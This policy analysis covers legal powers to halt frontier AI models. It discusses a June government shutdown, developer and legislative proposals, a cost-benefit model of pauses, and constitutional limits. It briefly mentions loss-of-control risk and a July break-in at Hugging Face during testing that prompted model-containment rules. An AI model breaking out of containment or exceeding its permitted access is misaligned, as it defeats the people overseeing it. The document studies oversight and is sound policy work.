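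The timetable has two weaknesses. First, the written determination can come too late. The June shutdown lasted 18 days and could have ended before the agency had to issue one. The 72-hour finding would have mattered more. If the review had started with Lutnick's letter, the finding would have been due on 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials. Second, the temporary order comes after the 72-hour review, which is too late if attackers are already using the model. A law could let the agency restrict a model immediately, with the restriction expiring after 72 hours unless the agency confirmed the threat.

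### Anthropic's June framework and OpenAI's alternative

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It addresses biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those three dangers.

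Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for enforcement. In its main design, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and outside evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

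The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies. For an imminent catastrophe, the framework suggests a provisional order that officials would have to reverse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

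Another suggested limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, Amazon's warning alone could not have justified an order against Fable 5. An outside evaluator, or Anthropic itself, would first have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe. The rule would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would make the agency depend on evaluators whom the developers may choose. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. Random assignment should be mandatory if an evaluator's finding is the only way to trigger a stop.

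In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release. Amodei would limit this power to the framework's four risks and add protection against political favouritism.

OpenAI had published a weaker proposal on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that it would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. An overloaded CAISI would therefore not delay releases, unlike an overloaded BIS. The consequences of a missed deadline should probably depend on the case. An emergency order against a model already in use should lapse if the government misses the deadline, because it has already had its chance to act. A developer that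 wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait longer, because nobody can reverse the release.

### Amodei's November outline

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but asked for legislation to slow the most advanced work. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five parts:

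- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, with disclosure of serious incidents.
- **Compulsory testing** by the government or licensed evaluators, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators** with roughly the same access as employees.
- **A speed limit** on using AI to build better AI.
- **Capability thresholds** that block training or deployment if safety and security have not kept up.

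The November outline would let the government stop work inside a company, which goes well beyond the June framework. This power would cover dangers that arise during testing, such as OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, but the outline, unlike Rasser's proposal, gives no deadlines or standards of evidence.

Amodei suggests a speed limit under which a company that trains a much stronger model should wait before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the recommended wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. The pause applies only to that use, so the company could still sell the model during the wait.

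Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the next model takes 120 days to build with its help. Each day the company waits to use the new model, it gets half as much done, so the wait delays the next model by half the wait's length. A 60-day wait adds 30 days, a 90-day wait adds 45, and Anthropic's 14-day wait adds seven. The assumed doubling is plausible because, according to The Straits Times, METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The real delay would probably be shorter, since the company could still use its previous model during the wait.

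Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants developers to stop altogether and calls the promised 14-day wait inadequate. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would give testers and regulators useful time. The 14-day waits look more like a trial of the procedure, and Amodei calls them an experiment.

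The law would also have to define when a model is "significantly" more capable. If it compared each model only with the one just before it, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Main limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
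| Rasser | Releases and models already in use, with four levels of response | The government must prove the danger, and orders lapse if it misses a deadline |
| Anthropic, June | New releases, and in extreme cases models already in use | Four listed grounds, possibly enforced only through a court |
| Amodei, November | Releases, training and internal use | An administrative process that still lacks details |
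| OpenAI, June | Nothing directly, since the evaluator cannot block a release | A late evaluation does not delay the developer |

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in late August. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he hoped to add rules on containing models. The act had many competitors. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, noted in mid-September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills on AI.

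Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a stop power would need substantial Republican support. A bill that gave companies deadlines, written reasons and access to a court might win some Republican votes, because it would also limit what the administration can already do by letter.

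### Objections to a stop power

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from the plan because it already has embedded evaluators and staff who write risk reports, while a new competitor would have to pay for both before selling a frontier model. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, comparing its tests and audits to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier.

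But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Spending and revenue thresholds would exempt most small companies, and a speed limit would restrict the leading developer more than a follower with no strong new model to set aside. Rasser argues that the June episode was itself a form of capture, because a competitor's private warning to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown without independent checks. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep the companies from choosing their own evaluators or writing the thresholds, but a less convincing reason to leave the power informal.

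*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, argues that the AI industry should not regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for slowing it. This argument supports letting elected governments decide the pace of AI development, and Amodei's November outline partly accepts it. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the likely veto as a chance to pass lighter rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

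*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic, but the industry was more divided than that suggests. According to Parekh, the heads of several rival companies endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Supporting a slower pace in general is easier than accepting a law that lets officials halt a particular training run.

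Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) thinks Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate but agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. This freedom would preserve some protection if a federal agency became too friendly with the industry. It could also allow several authorities to order a developer to stop, so a federal law would need to specify which of them can lift the stop.

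### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worth its cost if it prevents more expected harm than it causes:

p × s × H > c × d

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm a real danger would do if nobody acted, and s is the share of that harm the pause would prevent. The loss from each day of the pause is c, and d is the number of days it lasts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a full shutdown costs users and the developer $50 million a day for 18 days, or $900 million. If the danger is real, it would cause $10 billion of damage in that time, and the shutdown would prevent all of it. The shutdown breaks even if the chance that the danger is real is 9 percent ($900 million ÷ $10 billion). If the chance is only 5 percent, the shutdown prevents an expected $500 million of damage and leaves society $400 million worse off.

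Officials could instead limit the dangerous functions to vetted organisations. This would cost $5 million a day, or $90 million in total, and prevent 80 percent of the damage. It would break even if the chance of damage were about 1.1 percent. At 5 percent, it would prevent an expected $400 million of damage, for a net gain of $310 million.

The option of a narrower restriction also raises the probability of danger needed to justify a full shutdown. Compared with the restriction, a shutdown costs an extra $810 million whether or not the danger is real, and prevents an extra $2 billion of damage if it is. A shutdown is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the danger is real is above 40.5 percent. Officials who compare a shutdown only with doing nothing would shut the model down at 9 percent, even though a cheaper measure would be better.

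A quick review improves the result further. The table assumes a 5 percent chance of danger, damage that would build up evenly over the 18 days, and a three-day test that always gives the right answer.

| Response | Expected cost | Expected damage prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown for 18 days | $900 million | $500 million | −$400 million |
| Narrow restriction for 18 days | $90 million | $400 million | +$310 million |
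| Full shutdown for 3 days, continued only if the danger is real | $188 million | $500 million | +$313 million |
| Narrow restriction for 3 days, then a full shutdown only if the danger is real | $53 million | $483 million | +$431 million |

Combining a narrow restriction with a quick test works best, which supports the general design of Rasser's proposal. The ranking could change, and a full shutdown during the test would be easier to justify, if most of the damage would come in the first few hours or if the test often missed real dangers.

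The choice between a full shutdown and a narrow restriction also depends heavily on how much damage the danger could cause. If it could cause $1 trillion of damage, the full shutdown would be better whenever the chance of that happening is above about 0.4 percent. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.2 percent chance from a 0.6 percent one, so for the worst dangers the choice depends largely on a guess.

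A stop prevents much less if attackers can switch to a similar model. Suppose both measures become only a tenth as effective against the original $10 billion danger. The full shutdown then breaks even only if the chance of danger is 90 percent, and the narrow restriction breaks even at about 11 percent. A stop can increase the danger if defenders lose a tool they use to find and repair flaws. The daily cost may also rise over time, because some customers who move to a competitor won't come back. Rasser worries that unpredictable American shutdowns will push customers towards cheaper Chinese models.

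### What a stop cannot undo

Officials cannot recall published weights, but they can order large hosting companies to remove the files and can discourage law-abiding businesses from using them. Users still have any attack code they received before a hosted service was shut down, so a shutdown order should also require the developer to keep its logs and warn the likely targets.

Published research is equally hard to recall, but secrecy can work before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists voluntarily withheld several nuclear papers during the Second World War. One contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy helped because the paper might have corrected their mistake. Google's withheld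 quantum circuits, by contrast, stayed secret for only about two months.

AI development abroad limits how long one country can usefully stop alone. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Parekh cites his estimate that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A stop of a few weeks would therefore leave most of the American lead intact, but a year-long stop could erase it. Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 weights four days into Anthropic's shutdown, and no American official could have prevented it.

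Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with stricter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the theft of model weights. These measures could slow Chinese developers and give American regulators more time, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a Chinese model that already exists.

### Stopping a hosted service and stopping a quantum project

A developer can switch off a hosted AI service within hours and restore it within about a day, as the June order showed. Most of the harm from a shutdown falls on customers, who may lose a working product without warning. A stop order can also leave the danger inside the company, because the weights still exist and staff may continue to use them.

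A quantum hardware project is slow to stop and restart. Many machines need refrigerators that take days to reach their working temperature, and engineers must then recalibrate the qubits. An order should therefore usually forbid particular calculations or customers but let the owner keep the machine cold and maintained. Engineers may also leave for another company or country during a long halt. If half the team leaves, a six-month stop could delay the project by a year.

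The danger is also less urgent, because stopping one of today's quantum computers would prevent almost no codebreaking. Officials therefore have time to hold a hearing, consult outside physicists and publish their reasons before they act. That could change once machines have hundreds of reliable logical qubits and customers can reach them through the cloud. An emergency order would then more closely resemble one against an AI service, and the simplest order would suspend remote access without affecting the hardware.

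### Constitutional limits on approval and secrecy

Mark and Scher think American lawmakers could probably require companies to get approval before releasing a dangerous AI model. They think the First Amendment protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. Even if it protected more, they expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system as an "administrative prior restraint", a rule that requires speakers to get official permission before publishing.

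The Supreme Court set out the safeguards for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to bear the burden of proof and either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court had to decide promptly. Rasser's proposal similarly puts the burden on the government, sets short deadlines and provides for court review. Lutnick's order had none of these safeguards.

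It remains uncertain whether software is legally protected as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge agreed that the program's source code was protected speech. The appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court. Model weights seem closer to object code, since no one can read billions of numbers as an explanation. But a researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to speech protection than a company that sells access to a chatbot.

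Congress would also have to authorise the system clearly, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect a clear statute behind any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs, and that Legion LegalTech cited it in its suit over the June order. Even with a clear statute, the rules might come too slowly, because agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider comments before adopting a rule. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the emergency procedure into the law and leaving only the technical thresholds to the agency.

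The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain legal interests. Mark and Scher consider this a small obstacle but advise lawmakers to specify what right a developer has to build or sell a model, and when it begins. A company with a product already on the market would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing than one waiting for its first approval.

Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it restricts information about nuclear weapons even when a private scientist produces it. But Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

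The government came close to meeting that standard in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources. About six months later, the government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. Most AI papers are much less directly dangerous than a bomb design. A working attack on the encryption that banks use today would be more likely to meet the standard than a paper on training models more efficiently.
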